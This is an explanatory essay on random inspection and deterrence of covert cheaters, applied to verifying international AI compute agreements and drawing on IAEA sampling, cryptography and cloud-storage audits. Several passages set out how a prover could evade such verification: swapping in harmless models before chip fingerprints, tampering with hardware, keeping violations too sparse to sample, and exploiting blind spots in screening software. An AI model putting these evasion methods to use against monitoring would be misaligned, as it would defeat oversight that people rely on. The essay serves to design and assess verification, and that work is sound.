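# Random inspection and covert cheating: when catching one violation is enough to deter

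## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Random inspection enforces a rule by checking a few randomly chosen cases instead of all of them. Auditors, tax offices and arms-control inspectors use it where checking everything would cost too much or be too intrusive. The checks give a rough idea of how common cheating is. Perhaps more usefully, the prospect of a check may be enough to deter a cheater who has to keep the cheating secret.

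A warehouse holds 1,000 sealed boxes, and its owner has promised that none contains contraband. An inspector opens 20 of them, chosen at random. If one box contains contraband, the inspector has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If 200 do, the chance of finding at least one is about 99 percent. Suppose a single discovery would cost the owner the licence and the business. An owner who needs 200 boxes of contraband to make smuggling worthwhile would then be foolish to try, so opening 20 boxes in effect protects the whole warehouse.

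The owner in this example is the *prover*, the party that claims to follow the rule and submits to inspection. The inspector is the *verifier*. A *unit* is the smallest thing the verifier can check on its own (here a box, elsewhere an invoice or one computation on an AI chip), and a *violation* is a unit that breaks the rule. The owner is also a *covert adversary*, a party willing to break any rule as long as the risk of exposure is low enough. A smuggler who did not mind losing the business would not be a covert adversary, and opening boxes at random would do little to stop him.

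### Cankaya's version

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies this reasoning to agreements on AI between rival states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the paper as a working draft in June 2026, and Cankaya invited specialists to correct it. He imagines that the United States, China and others have agreed to rules like reporting every AI system during and after training, deploying only systems on an approved list, and banning certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Each side then needs a way to check what the other side's data centers are doing.

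Cankaya assumes the worst about both parties. The prover is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies, and it has some of the best hackers in the world. The verifier is just as capable and would like to steal the prover's models and code during inspections. Nobody knows how to make every secret computation physically impossible for such a prover. Cankaya argues that this isn't necessary, because even a hostile member of an agreement wants its evasion to stay secret.

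Cankaya's argument contrasts open and covert attackers. An open attacker can try as often as it likes, by any method available, and loses little when an attempt fails, so the defender has to win every time. A covert attacker fails for good if the other side exposes it even once, so the attacker has to win every time instead. Cankaya calls this an inversion of the fortress problem and draws two practical lessons from it. The defender can stack several imperfect detection methods until an attempt is no longer worth the risk. Defense also takes far fewer resources, since "random sampling only needs to catch a single instance of cheating."

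His ideal is that any evasion should be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. This is a good deal weaker than preventing all cheating, which he does not promise to do, but it is much easier to achieve.

Cankaya himself raises a complication. A covert attacker can build a replica of the verification equipment, practise on it in private with the same freedom to fail as an open attacker, and then use only the attacks that worked. Cankaya answers that the real attempt must still get past every layer at once, each time. For sampling in particular, a different answer seems to me better. Even if practice helps an attacker defeat a device, the owner of a warehouse can't learn by practising which boxes the inspector will pick at random.

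### Where the covert adversary comes from

Cankaya took his model of the cheater from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2007 paper by Aumann and Lindell, deals with secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Cryptographers had two standard models of a dishonest participant. A "semi-honest" participant follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a "malicious" one may do anything. Protocols against semi-honest participants were efficient but gave weak protection. Those against malicious participants gave strong protection, but nearly all were too inefficient for practical use.

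Aumann and Lindell put the covert adversary between the semi-honest and malicious ones. It will actively cheat unless it expects to be caught. They thought this described "many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings", where companies and institutions can't risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation, and gave the election of a country-club president as a smaller example. They stated this as a belief, without data on how firms or governments behave, and their proofs concern only the protocols.

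Their efficient protocol resembles the warehouse example. One party prepares two encrypted copies of the program they will run together. The other party picks one copy at random to be opened for inspection, then uses the other copy. If the first party has rigged one of the copies, it has an even chance of being caught, and preparing more copies raises that chance. In the least demanding variant, this takes only about twice as much work as the basic protocol for semi-honest parties.

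Two features of the original cryptographic model are easily overlooked when it is applied to diplomacy. First, Aumann and Lindell assumed that a covert adversary weighs the risk of exposure against the benefits of cheating, so they let users set the guaranteed chance of detection to suit their circumstances. Second, cheating can still succeed under their guarantee. A party that cheats may well obtain the others' secrets, and the honest parties have only a fair chance of learning that it cheated. According to Cankaya, cheating is not worthwhile when the likelihood of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

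Shavit (2023) had applied the idea to AI three years before Cankaya. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a scheme for checking rules on the training of large AI models, and describes the prover as a covert adversary that breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Each AI chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the part of the model it is working on. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and for every fingerprint they find, the prover must provide a record of the training that produced it. A large training run uses a great many chips, and the inspectors need to find only one of them.

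People working in arms control made the deterrence half of the argument decades before either author. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to make sure that states do not divert material to weapons, wrote in the early 1980s that its inspections serve in part to deter breaches through the risk of early detection and the "ignominy and sanctions" that might follow. The agency called this a subsidiary purpose and said the chief value of inspection was to give other countries evidence that a state was keeping its word. The model agreement for these inspections gives deterrence a more prominent place. Its objective, in the passage that *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces, is timely detection of diversion, together with deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

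### Three claims in one

The argument that "one lapse is enough" combines three claims. The statistical claim is that a random sample will probably include a violation. The claim about evidence is that a single finding proves cheating. The claim about motives is that the prospect of exposure changes the decision to cheat. Any of them can fail while the others hold. The inspector may not open a bad box. If the inspector does open one, the owner may blame a supplier, and nobody may be able to show otherwise. Even if the proof is beyond dispute, the fine may be less than a week's profit.

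The statistical claim is the most secure, because it follows from arithmetic if the inspector knows how many violations to expect and can draw a fair sample.

Proof takes more work. Shavit designs the whole scheme so that a fingerprint from even one chip would be enough to prove that a forbidden training run took place. A prover could refuse to hand over the chip or the records, but Shavit treats refusal itself as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. Aumann and Lindell's definition requires that a protocol accuse only parties that really cheated (apart from a negligible chance of error), because otherwise a cheater could blame the accusation on an anomaly in the protocol. That condition is harder to impose on a data center than on a cryptographic protocol, and Cankaya grants that a mismatch in the records might come from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory.

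Much of the technical literature stops short of deterrence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would have to follow for detection to deter anyone. This is a reasonable division of labor, but a system that met every technical requirement in such a survey might still not deter anyone.

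*Calling Out Cheaters*, a cryptography paper that builds on Aumann and Lindell's work, describes a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate proving that the other side cheated. Outsiders can check the certificate, and a dishonest party cannot forge one to frame an innocent party. Its authors believe that public humiliation or legal consequences would frighten a cheater far more than private discovery, so even a small chance of detection would be enough to deter. If they are right, a verifier can strengthen deterrence with better evidence as well as with more inspections. But this too is a conjecture about how people behave, and the cryptography does not test it.

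### What has to be true

For a small random sample to deter a covert adversary, six things have to hold:

1. The verifier's list of units is complete.
2. The prover cannot predict which units the verifier will check.
3. A check on a violation reliably flags it.
4. A flag means cheating and not an accident.
5. Being caught costs the prover more than cheating gains, once the prover has allowed for the chance of getting away with it.
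6. The forbidden aim needs many violations.

The premise about the list is the easiest to overlook. An owner can keep one warehouse spotless and break the rules in a second that the inspector has never heard of. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the task in two: verifying that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and verifying that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or in hidden ones. Random sampling of declared work addresses only the first. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onward, which looks feasible because very few companies can make them, but concedes that buyers already hold hundreds of thousands of older chips that governments may be unable to locate. Cankaya does not try to solve this problem in the draft. In the discussion under the online copy, *A System Overview for Near-Term,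 Low-Trust AI Compute*, the problem is described as very important but out of scope, and as more political than technical.

Shavit's design also shows why the argument needs its second and third premises. The chips store their fingerprints at random moments because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before each fingerprint was stored. Inspectors have to examine the sampled chips physically because a prover with unlimited access to its own hardware can probably corrupt whatever the chips report about themselves. Shavit expects most such tampering to leave damage that an inspector would notice.

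The consequences of being caught depend heavily on who the prover is. A company that breaks a domestic rule faces civil and criminal penalties. A government that breaks an agreement with another government faces whatever the other side is willing and able to do, which may be very little, and it might accept a great deal of embarrassment to gain a military advantage.

The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the number of violations, as Shavit's figures show. They assume that a prover owns 100,000 chips and that the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, the verifier would have to inspect about 24,300 chips a year. For a run some 400 times larger, it would have to inspect only 60, because the larger run leaves traces on far more chips and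 even a small sample is very likely to include one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) has a similar calculation for a world with 2.5 billion usable chips. If a serious violation used 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 chips annually to have the same 90 percent chance of catching it. If it used only 10,000, they would need to examine ten times as many.

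Baker and colleagues stay at the favorable end of this range by considering only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Cankaya is more ambitious and addresses the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose, which he considers the hardest violation to defend against. Some banned purposes may be small. A covert influence campaign presumably takes a great many computations, but helping one group with one step towards a biological weapon might take only a few, and a sparse sample would very probably miss them. Cankaya asks readers what scale of covert evasion would be consequential and does not claim to know.

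## How many random checks does it take to catch one violation?

The easiest way to calculate the chance of catching a violation is to work out the chance of missing all of them. Suppose that a share p of the units are violations, and that a check on a violation flags it with probability d, the *check reliability*. One random check then flags a violation with probability pd, because the verifier has to pick a bad unit and also recognize it as bad. The check comes up empty with probability 1 − pd, and n independent checks all come up empty with probability (1 − pd)^n. The *detection probability* q, the chance of at least one flag, is therefore

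q = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If 1 percent of units are violations and the checks are perfectly reliable (d = 1), 100 random checks give a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and 300 give a 95 percent chance.

A second formula starts from the violations instead of the checks. Suppose the verifier checks each unit with the same probability s, the *sampling rate*, and the prover has committed k violations. Each violation escapes with probability 1 − sd, and the prover gets away with it only if all k escape:

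q = 1 − (1 − sd)^k

At a sampling rate of 1 percent, a single violation has a 99 percent chance of going undetected. With 300 violations, the chance that all of them go undetected is only 5 percent.

The two formulas give nearly the same answer when the sample and the share of violations are both small. In a population of N units, the verifier makes n = sN checks and the prover commits k = pN violations, so npd and skd are both equal to the expected number of flags. The chance of getting at least one flag is about 63 percent when the expected number is 1, 90 percent when it is 2.3, and 95 percent when it is 3.

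The size of the population does not appear in the first formula at all. If 1 percent of the units are bad, every draw has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a bad one, whether the verifier is drawing from a thousand boxes or a billion AI requests. Size starts to matter only when the sample uses up a noticeable part of the population. An inspector doesn't open the same box twice, so each clean box slightly raises the share of bad ones among those that remain. With perfectly reliable checks, the exact formula for this sampling "without replacement" is

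q = 1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

For the warehouse with 200 bad boxes out of 1,000 and 20 inspections, the correction raises the detection probability only negligibly, from 98.85 to 98.90 percent. It matters more if the inspector opens half the warehouse and only one box is bad. The true chance of finding that box is 50 percent, while the simpler formula gives 39 percent. The simpler formula never overstates the chance of detection, so a verifier can use it safely.

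### What a clean audit rules out

A verifier who has found nothing wants to know how much cheating could still be going on. Cankaya answers this in an appendix to his draft by solving the first formula for p, the share of violations. If n perfectly reliable checks all come up clean, the share at which that result would have had only a 5 percent chance is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n. His figures are as follows.

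| Clean checks | Rules out a violating share above (95% confidence) | Chance of detecting a 1% share | Chance of detecting a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | almost 100% | 99.995% |

So 300 clean checks rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a violating share above about 1 percent, and 3,000 rule out one above about 0.1 percent. "95 percent confidence" means that if the true share were above the limit, fewer than 5 percent of such audits would find no violations. It does not mean that the prover is 95 percent likely to be honest, because that also depends on how likely cheating was before the audit.

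Cankaya correctly points out that the number of checks needed for a given limit does not grow with the amount of computing under inspection, which is very helpful to a verifier facing an enormous data center. But the limit is a share of all requests, so it can still allow a lot of cheating when there are many requests. His example is a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checks some 11,000 of them, or one in 1.6 million, finding no violations that day rules out a violating share above 0.028 percent. A prover could therefore make nearly 5 million forbidden requests in a day and still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing the audit. If it made only 100, its chance of being caught that day would be about 1 in 15,000.

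The number of violations that the forbidden aim requires therefore decides whether sparse sampling is any use. For the same fleet, the second formula gives the number of perfectly reliable checks the verifier would need for a 95 percent chance of catching the prover within the day:

| Violations the prover needs in a day | Share of requests to check | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 16 billion |
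| 100 | 3% | 500 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 51,000 |

A prover that cheats every day is more likely to be caught the longer it continues, because each day brings another chance of detection. Suppose it makes 10,000 forbidden requests a day and the verifier makes 11,000 checks a day. The chance of detection is about 0.6 percent on any one day but roughly 91 percent over a year. With 100 forbidden requests a day, the chance over a year is only about 2 percent. Checking over a long period helps the verifier only if the prover must keep cheating for that long and detection would still come early enough to prevent the harm.

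The verifier can also choose what counts as a unit. Cankaya favors small ones, such as a single pass through an AI model instead of a whole answer. If every pass in a forbidden answer is recognizably forbidden, dividing answers into passes multiplies the violations and the units by the same factor. The share of units that are violations stays the same, so the verifier needs no more checks, and each one takes less work. The advantage shrinks if the forbidden purpose shows up only in one part of the answer, or only in the answer as a whole. Checking a pass may show which model ran, but it is less likely to show that somebody was planning an influence campaign.

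### How nuclear inspectors set the number

The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around an explicit threshold for how much cheating matters. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines this threshold, the *significant quantity*, roughly as the amount of material from which somebody might be able to build a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for the material that a weapons program would unavoidably lose in processing.

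Under the IAEA's standard criteria, the inspection goal for a facility is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity or more over an accounting period, and to detect a sudden diversion in time. The time available depends on the material. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months.

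The significant quantity gives inspectors a minimum number of violations to look for. Imagine a store of 1,000 containers, each holding 0.4 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kilograms has to empty at least 20 of them and falsify the records for those 20. Call this number r. If the inspectors measure n of the N containers, each falsified container escapes with probability of about 1 − n/N, and all r of them escape with probability (1 − n/N)^r. The inspectors choose the largest chance of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept, β, and solve for n:

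n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

This is the IAEA's basic sample-size formula, which is the second formula above rearranged for perfectly reliable checks. With N = 1,000, r = 20 and β = 0.1, the twentieth root of 0.1 is about 0.891, so n comes to 108.75, which the inspectors round up to 109. Measuring about a ninth of the containers gives them a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The exact calculation without replacement gives 108, so the approximation requires one extra measurement.

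The number of measurements needed depends heavily on how much each container holds. If each of the 1,000 containers held 4 kilograms, the state would need to empty only two, and the inspectors would have to measure 684 for the same chance of detection. If each held 0.08 kilograms, the state would need to empty 100, and 23 measurements would be enough. The number also grows with the size of the store. With 10,000 containers of 0.4 kilograms, the inspectors would need 1,088 measurements instead of 109, because the state would still need to empty only 20 containers and could hide them among more. Cankaya's sample stays the same size as the fleet grows because he fixes the share of the fleet in violation, whereas the IAEA fixes the amount of material that would be dangerous. For an agreement about dangerous activities, the IAEA's approach seems the better model.

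The agency lists three common verification levels, with desired detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent. For the store of 1,000 containers with r = 20, reaching these probabilities takes 12, 35 and 109 measurements. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes more than twice as many additional measurements as reaching 50 percent. At the lowest level, inspectors accept an 80 percent chance that a single inspection will miss the diversion.

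An AI agreement would need its own version of the significant quantity for each activity it bans. Nuclear inspectors have a reasonable starting point in the physics of the weapons. A large training run may have a comparable minimum size at any given time, but better algorithms can lower it. Cankaya doesn't set a threshold for misuse of an approved model. Without an estimate of that threshold, a verifier can calculate the largest share of violations that could have occurred despite a clean audit, but can't tell whether that share is harmless.

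### Making small violations useless

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic to check on companies that store other people's files. A storage company might delete data that customers rarely open and resell the space, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation. Downloading everything to check is slow and expensive, so Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed a spot check in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*. Before uploading a file, the customer divides it into blocks and computes a cryptographic tag for each. Later the customer names some blocks at random, and the company must combine those blocks and their tags into a short proof, which it can't produce without the blocks.

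If the company has corrupted 1 percent of a file of 10,000 blocks, a customer who checks 460 random blocks has a better than 99 percent chance of discovering it, according to *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the longer version of this work by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues. The customer would need to check about the same number of blocks in a much larger file with 1 percent corruption. In a test on a 64-megabyte file, sampling cut the time for a check from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

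The weakness is also the same. If the company has lost a single block out of 10,000, asking about 460 blocks will reveal the loss less than 5 percent of the time, and one lost block can be enough to ruin an encrypted file. Checking many more blocks would take a lot of work, so Ateniese and colleagues instead add redundant blocks that the customer can use to reconstruct missing ones. In one of their configurations, every 100 blocks of data get 8 extra blocks, and the customer can recover the data unless at least nine of the 108 are missing. The customer also shuffles and encrypts the blocks so that an attacker can't tell which ones belong together. The attacker then has to damage a large part of the file to have a good chance of destroying nine blocks from one group, and random checks are good at finding damage on that scale. For what they consider reasonable settings, Ateniese and colleagues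 report that the chance of a successful attack falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10 billion.

An attack on the file succeeds only if it does damage and escapes detection, so the customer can improve security without adding checks by making small attacks harmless. The same may sometimes be possible elsewhere. For example, storing plutonium in smaller containers forces a thief to open more of them. It is far less clear whether anyone could design rules for AI so that a few forbidden requests achieve nothing, and for some dangerous information it is probably impossible.

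### When checks miss

The figures so far have assumed that a check on a violation always flags it. The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability that an inspector who measures it will identify it as false, and warns that the second may reduce the actual detection probability below the planned one. In the example with 1,000 containers, suppose inspectors identify a falsified container only half the time when they measure it (d = 0.5). The 109 measurements then give a 67 percent chance of detection instead of 90 percent. To reach 90 percent, inspectors would have to measure about 218 containers, twice as many as before.

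If checks are very unreliable, even a complete inspection may miss every violation. If d were 0.1, measuring all 1,000 containers once would give only an 88 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 20 false ones.

Reliability also depends on how the prover cheats. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, from partial defects, where some fraction remains, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is gone. The state in the example could still collect 8 kilograms by leaving every container in place and taking 2 percent from each. Every container would then be a violation, so the inspectors would be sure to select one, but they would have trouble recognizing it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure nuclear material without destroying a sample have a relative uncertainty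 of 1 to 10 percent. Laboratory methods that use up a sample reach 0.1 to 1 percent. With an instrument that is accurate to 5 percent, inspectors could not distinguish a 2 percent shortfall in one container from measurement error.

Whether more measurements help depends on where the 5 percent error comes from. If the errors are random and independent, some readings will be too high and others too low. Averaging over 109 containers shrinks the error to about half a percent, so a consistent 2 percent shortfall stands out. But if the instrument always reads 2 percent too high, it will hide the shortfall. The IAEA calls this systematic error and notes that repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Inspectors can estimate it by measuring a standard whose content they already know.

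The detection formulas have the same limitation, because they treat every check as an independent chance to detect a violation. Suppose 1 percent of units are violations, the verifier makes 1,000 checks, and each check has an independent 50 percent chance of recognizing a violation. The detection probability is 99.3 percent. Now suppose all the checks use the same screening software, and there is a 50 percent chance that the software can't recognize this kind of violation. The average reliability is still 50 percent, but the detection probability is now also 50 percent, and a million more checks would not raise it. Cankaya's table excludes this problem by assuming that every check finds any flaw in what it examines. That may be reasonable for confirming that a recorded computation produced its recorded output. It is much less reasonable for judging what somebody meant to do with the output,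 and a prover would have a strong incentive to look for purposes that the software fails to recognize.

The IAEA handles imperfect measurements by dividing its sample among several methods. Inspectors measure many items with quick instruments that can find gross defects, and a few with the slower, more precise methods needed to find small defects. Using several methods helps with shared blind spots as long as the methods fail for different reasons. If a second kind of screening software also had a 50 percent chance of being blind to the violation, independently of the first, using both could raise the detection probability to up to 75 percent.

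## When is a chance of being caught enough to deter?

Even a high detection probability will not deter a prover that has little to lose. The probability needed to deter cheating depends on the prover's gain G if the cheating goes undetected and its loss L if it is detected, both compared with following the rule.

Often detection wipes out the gain, as when customs officers seize a smuggler's goods. The cheater then wins G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, where q is the detection probability. On average, cheating is worth

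(1 − q)G − qL

which is no better than honesty when

q ≥ G/(G + L)

If contraband would earn the warehouse owner $1 million and discovery would destroy a business worth $9 million, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the owner. If discovery would cost the owner only the goods and a $1 million fine, the chance must be 50 percent.

In other cases the cheater keeps the gain. A company that has copied a rival's secret formula still knows it after losing the lawsuit. It collects G whether or not anyone catches it, so the expected penalty has to outweigh the whole gain:

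qL ≥ G, or q ≥ G/L

When L is smaller than G, no detection probability is high enough, because q can't exceed 1. The company would copy the formula even if it were certain to lose in court.

| Loss compared with gain | Detection needed if the cheater forfeits the gain | Detection needed if the cheater keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% | Impossible |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| 4 times as large | 20% | 25% |
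| 9 times as large | 10% | 11% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 1.01% |

Whether a caught cheater keeps the gain hardly matters when the penalty is severe, but it matters a great deal when the gain and the loss are of similar size. In either case, deterrence depends on the value of q that the prover believes, so extra checks the prover never hears about may catch more cheating but don't discourage it.

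Cankaya credits Aumann and Lindell with the threshold that the likelihood of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain, but the inequality is his own interpretation. It does not appear in their 2007 paper, or in the introduction and definitions of the longer 2010 version, to which he links. They come closest when they remark that a cheater may weigh the risk of exposure against the benefits, but they put no values on the gain or the loss. The inequality is still faithful to the spirit of their work. Schwartzbach (2022) writes that later protocols of this kind rest on the assumption that the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit of cheating.

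*Calling Out Cheaters*, a 2012 cryptography paper by Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi, does derive a threshold. They assign values to honest behavior, successful cheating and getting caught, and their threshold equals G/(G + L). Cankaya's wording most naturally describes a cheater that keeps the gain when caught. It can also describe one that forfeits the gain, if "expected gain" already accounts for the chance of getting caught and so means (1 − q)G.

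### Severity, certainty and attitudes to risk

Economists have applied this kind of reasoning to law enforcement since Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. Crime is costly to society, but so is fighting it. According to Fleury's (2019) encyclopedia entry on the essay, Becker concluded that there is an optimal amount of crime, which a government can reach by choosing the right combination of punishment and probability of conviction.

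In a later lecture, Becker explained that a government can spend less on catching criminals and keep the expected punishment the same by punishing those it convicts more severely. A verifier might find this attractive, since inspections are expensive and intrusive, while a threat costs little until someone has to carry it out. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning leads to almost no inspections and a ruinous penalty. One obstacle is that nobody can lose more than they have, so doubling a fine that would already bankrupt a company adds nothing to L.

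Attitudes to risk are another. The thresholds above assume a *risk-neutral* prover, which cares only about the average outcome. A *risk-averse* prover would turn down an even bet of $10 million, and a *risk-seeking* one would enjoy it. Economists represent these attitudes with a utility function U, which gives the value a party places on each level of wealth. If the prover starts with wealth W and forfeits the gain when caught, it is better off honest when

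q ≥ [U(W + G) − U(W)] / [U(W + G) − U(W − L)]

For a risk-neutral prover, utility is proportional to wealth, so the formula reduces to G/(G + L). The table shows the detection probability needed to deter a prover who has wealth of 100 and could gain 10 by cheating. Utility is the square root of wealth for the risk-averse prover and the square of wealth for the risk-seeking one.

| Prover | Detection needed if the loss is 10 | Detection needed if the loss is 90 |
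|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 48.7% | 6.7% |
| Risk-neutral | 50% | 10% |
| Risk-seeking | 52.5% | 17.5% |

A 50 percent chance of losing 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 90 both only just deter the risk-neutral prover. The rare, severe penalty deters the risk-averse prover by a comfortable margin. The risk-seeking prover would cheat in both cases, and to deter it the verifier would have to raise the chance of detection by three quarters for the rare penalty but only by a twentieth for the smaller, more likely one. Becker likewise concluded that criminals who like risk are deterred more by a higher chance of conviction than by severe punishment, so a government that faces them should be careful about cutting its police.

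When offenders forfeit their gains if caught, even a risk-neutral offender responds more to certainty than to severity, because a higher chance of being caught makes losing the gain more likely as well as incurring the penalty. A stronger response to certainty therefore implies that offenders like taking risks only if they keep their gains. Suppose the gain and the penalty are both 10 and the detection probability is 50 percent. Raising the probability by a tenth, to 55 percent, lowers the average value of cheating by 1, while raising the penalty by a tenth, to 11, lowers it by only 0.5. If both changes cost the same, the verifier should raise the detection probability.

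### How much will a cheater risk?

So far the prover has decided only whether to cheat. Usually it can also decide how much, and every additional violation raises both the gain and the risk. Suppose that each violation is worth g, that the verifier checks each unit with probability s, and that the checks are perfect. A single discovery costs the prover L and everything it has gained. A prover that commits k violations escapes with probability (1 − s)^k, so on average the cheating is worth

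(gk + L)(1 − s)^k − L

To find the most profitable k, compare the benefit of one more violation with its risk. The extra violation adds g. With probability s, it also leads to a discovery that costs the prover L and the gk it would otherwise have kept. The prover should stop when s(gk + L) is about equal to g, so for small sampling rates the best number of violations is

k ≈ 1/s − L/g

If this comes out at zero or below, the prover does best not to cheat at all.

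Take a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, a gain of 1 per violation and a loss of 500. The formula gives 1,000 − 500, so the prover commits about 500 violations and accepts a 39 percent chance of being caught. Other choices do worse:

| Violations | Chance of being caught | Average value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 43 |
| 500 | 39% | 106 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 52 |
| 1,500 | 78% | −54 |
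| 10,000 | 99.995% | −499.5 |

This audit limits how much the prover cheats but does not stop it from cheating altogether. Cheating is limited partly because the more the prover has gained from it, the more it stands to lose from the next violation. Even with no penalty (L = 0), the prover would stop at about 1,000 violations to protect its gains.

Now suppose the forbidden aim is worthless with fewer than 10,000 violations. The prover then has to choose between the last row of the table and honesty. Its chance of escaping would be about 0.005 percent, so cheating would be worthwhile only if success were worth around 11 million, or 22,000 times what the prover stands to lose. The same audit that failed to deter 500 petty violations now deters the prover completely.

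Random audits therefore deter large undertakings better than petty cheating. In this example, the audit deters a project that pays off gradually only if the project needs more than about 1,250 violations. This may suit an agreement meant to prevent dangerous activities, but it is less suitable for a tax office, since many small evasions can add up to a lot of money.

To deter petty cheating as well, the verifier must make even the first violation unprofitable, which requires a sampling rate of at least g/(g + L). This is the threshold from the start of the section, applied to one violation. In the example, the verifier could do this by doubling either the sampling rate or the loss. If a check recognizes a violation only half the time, the effective sampling rate falls by half, and the most profitable number of violations rises from 500 to 1,500.

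Deterrence depends on how many separately detectable acts the aim requires, rather than on its total value. If a single violation were worth 10,000, the prover would face a 0.1 percent chance of discovery and would certainly go ahead. Deterring the prover with a loss of 500 would then take a sampling rate of about 95 percent.

The advantage against large undertakings also depends on the prover forfeiting its gains. Suppose it keeps them and pays a fixed penalty of 5,000 if caught. At the same sampling rate, 100 violations bring in 100 and carry an expected penalty of 476, so they are not worthwhile. But 10,000 violations bring in 10,000, so even an almost certain penalty of 5,000 leaves a large profit. The fixed penalty therefore deters only small-scale cheating. To deter large undertakings too, the verifier has to make the penalty grow with the offense or find the violations before the prover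 can benefit from them. For example, inspectors who discover a hidden stockpile of weapons can demand its destruction, but this helps little once the weapons have been used.

### How cryptographers define deterrence

Aumann and Lindell wanted a definition of security that allows some cheating to succeed but makes it risky. Cryptographers usually define security by imagining a trusted outsider who takes each party's private input, computes the result and reveals nothing else. A real protocol is secure if a dishonest party can do no more harm in it than in this imaginary arrangement. Cheating succeeds when a party does something the outsider would have made impossible, such as learning a rival's bid in a sealed auction.

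Aumann and Lindell describe two unsuccessful attempts to define a covert adversary. The obvious one is to call an adversary covert if its messages look like those of an honest party, and then to protect only against such adversaries. One problem is that a difference in behavior may not be noticeable on any particular occasion. In the 2010 version, they give the example of a cheater that tosses a coin for the group and makes 1 come up twice as often as 0. When the coin comes up 1, the others have no evidence of cheating, since a fair coin comes up 1 half the time.

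The honest parties may also have no practical way to tell the two kinds of message apart. If the protocol included a test for this, the cheater would know about it and might evade it. Finally, a party that accepted even a one-in-a-million risk of exposure would no longer count as covert, so a protocol could satisfy the definition and still let that party steal everyone's secrets every time.

The second attempt at a definition requires the protocol itself to detect cheating. When someone cheats, there must be at least a fixed probability, ε, that the honest parties receive a message naming the cheater. The difficulty is an adversary that behaves honestly 99 percent of the time and cheats in the remaining 1 percent. Nobody can catch it in more than 1 percent of cases, because it does nothing wrong in the rest, so no protocol can meet the definition if ε is one half.

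Aumann and Lindell solve this by tying the chance of detection to the chance of cheating. The honest parties must catch the adversary with a probability of at least ε times the probability that it successfully cheats. For the adversary that cheats 1 percent of the time, ε = 1/2 now requires detection in at least 0.5 percent of all runs. An adversary that cheats less often is caught less often overall, but its odds of escaping detection each time it cheats don't improve.

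The *deterrence factor* ε is a guaranteed minimum for q, the probability of detecting a party that attempts to cheat. The guarantee applies to every adversary with realistic computing power, including a completely malicious one that doesn't care about exposure. Covert adversaries motivate the definition, but the proofs do not assume that the adversary is covert.

The definition has three versions. The weakest, the "failed simulation" formulation, requires only the proportion between cheating and detection just described. It could still let an adversary cheat only when the other parties' secrets make it worthwhile. For instance, a trick might go unnoticed if another party's secret input is 0 but expose the cheater if it is 1.

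The "explicit cheat" formulation closes this gap by making the adversary decide whether to cheat before it learns anything. In the imaginary arrangement, the adversary can tell the trusted outsider that it wants to cheat. The outsider gives it everyone's inputs and then exposes it with probability ε. If the adversary escapes exposure, it can also choose the results the others receive.

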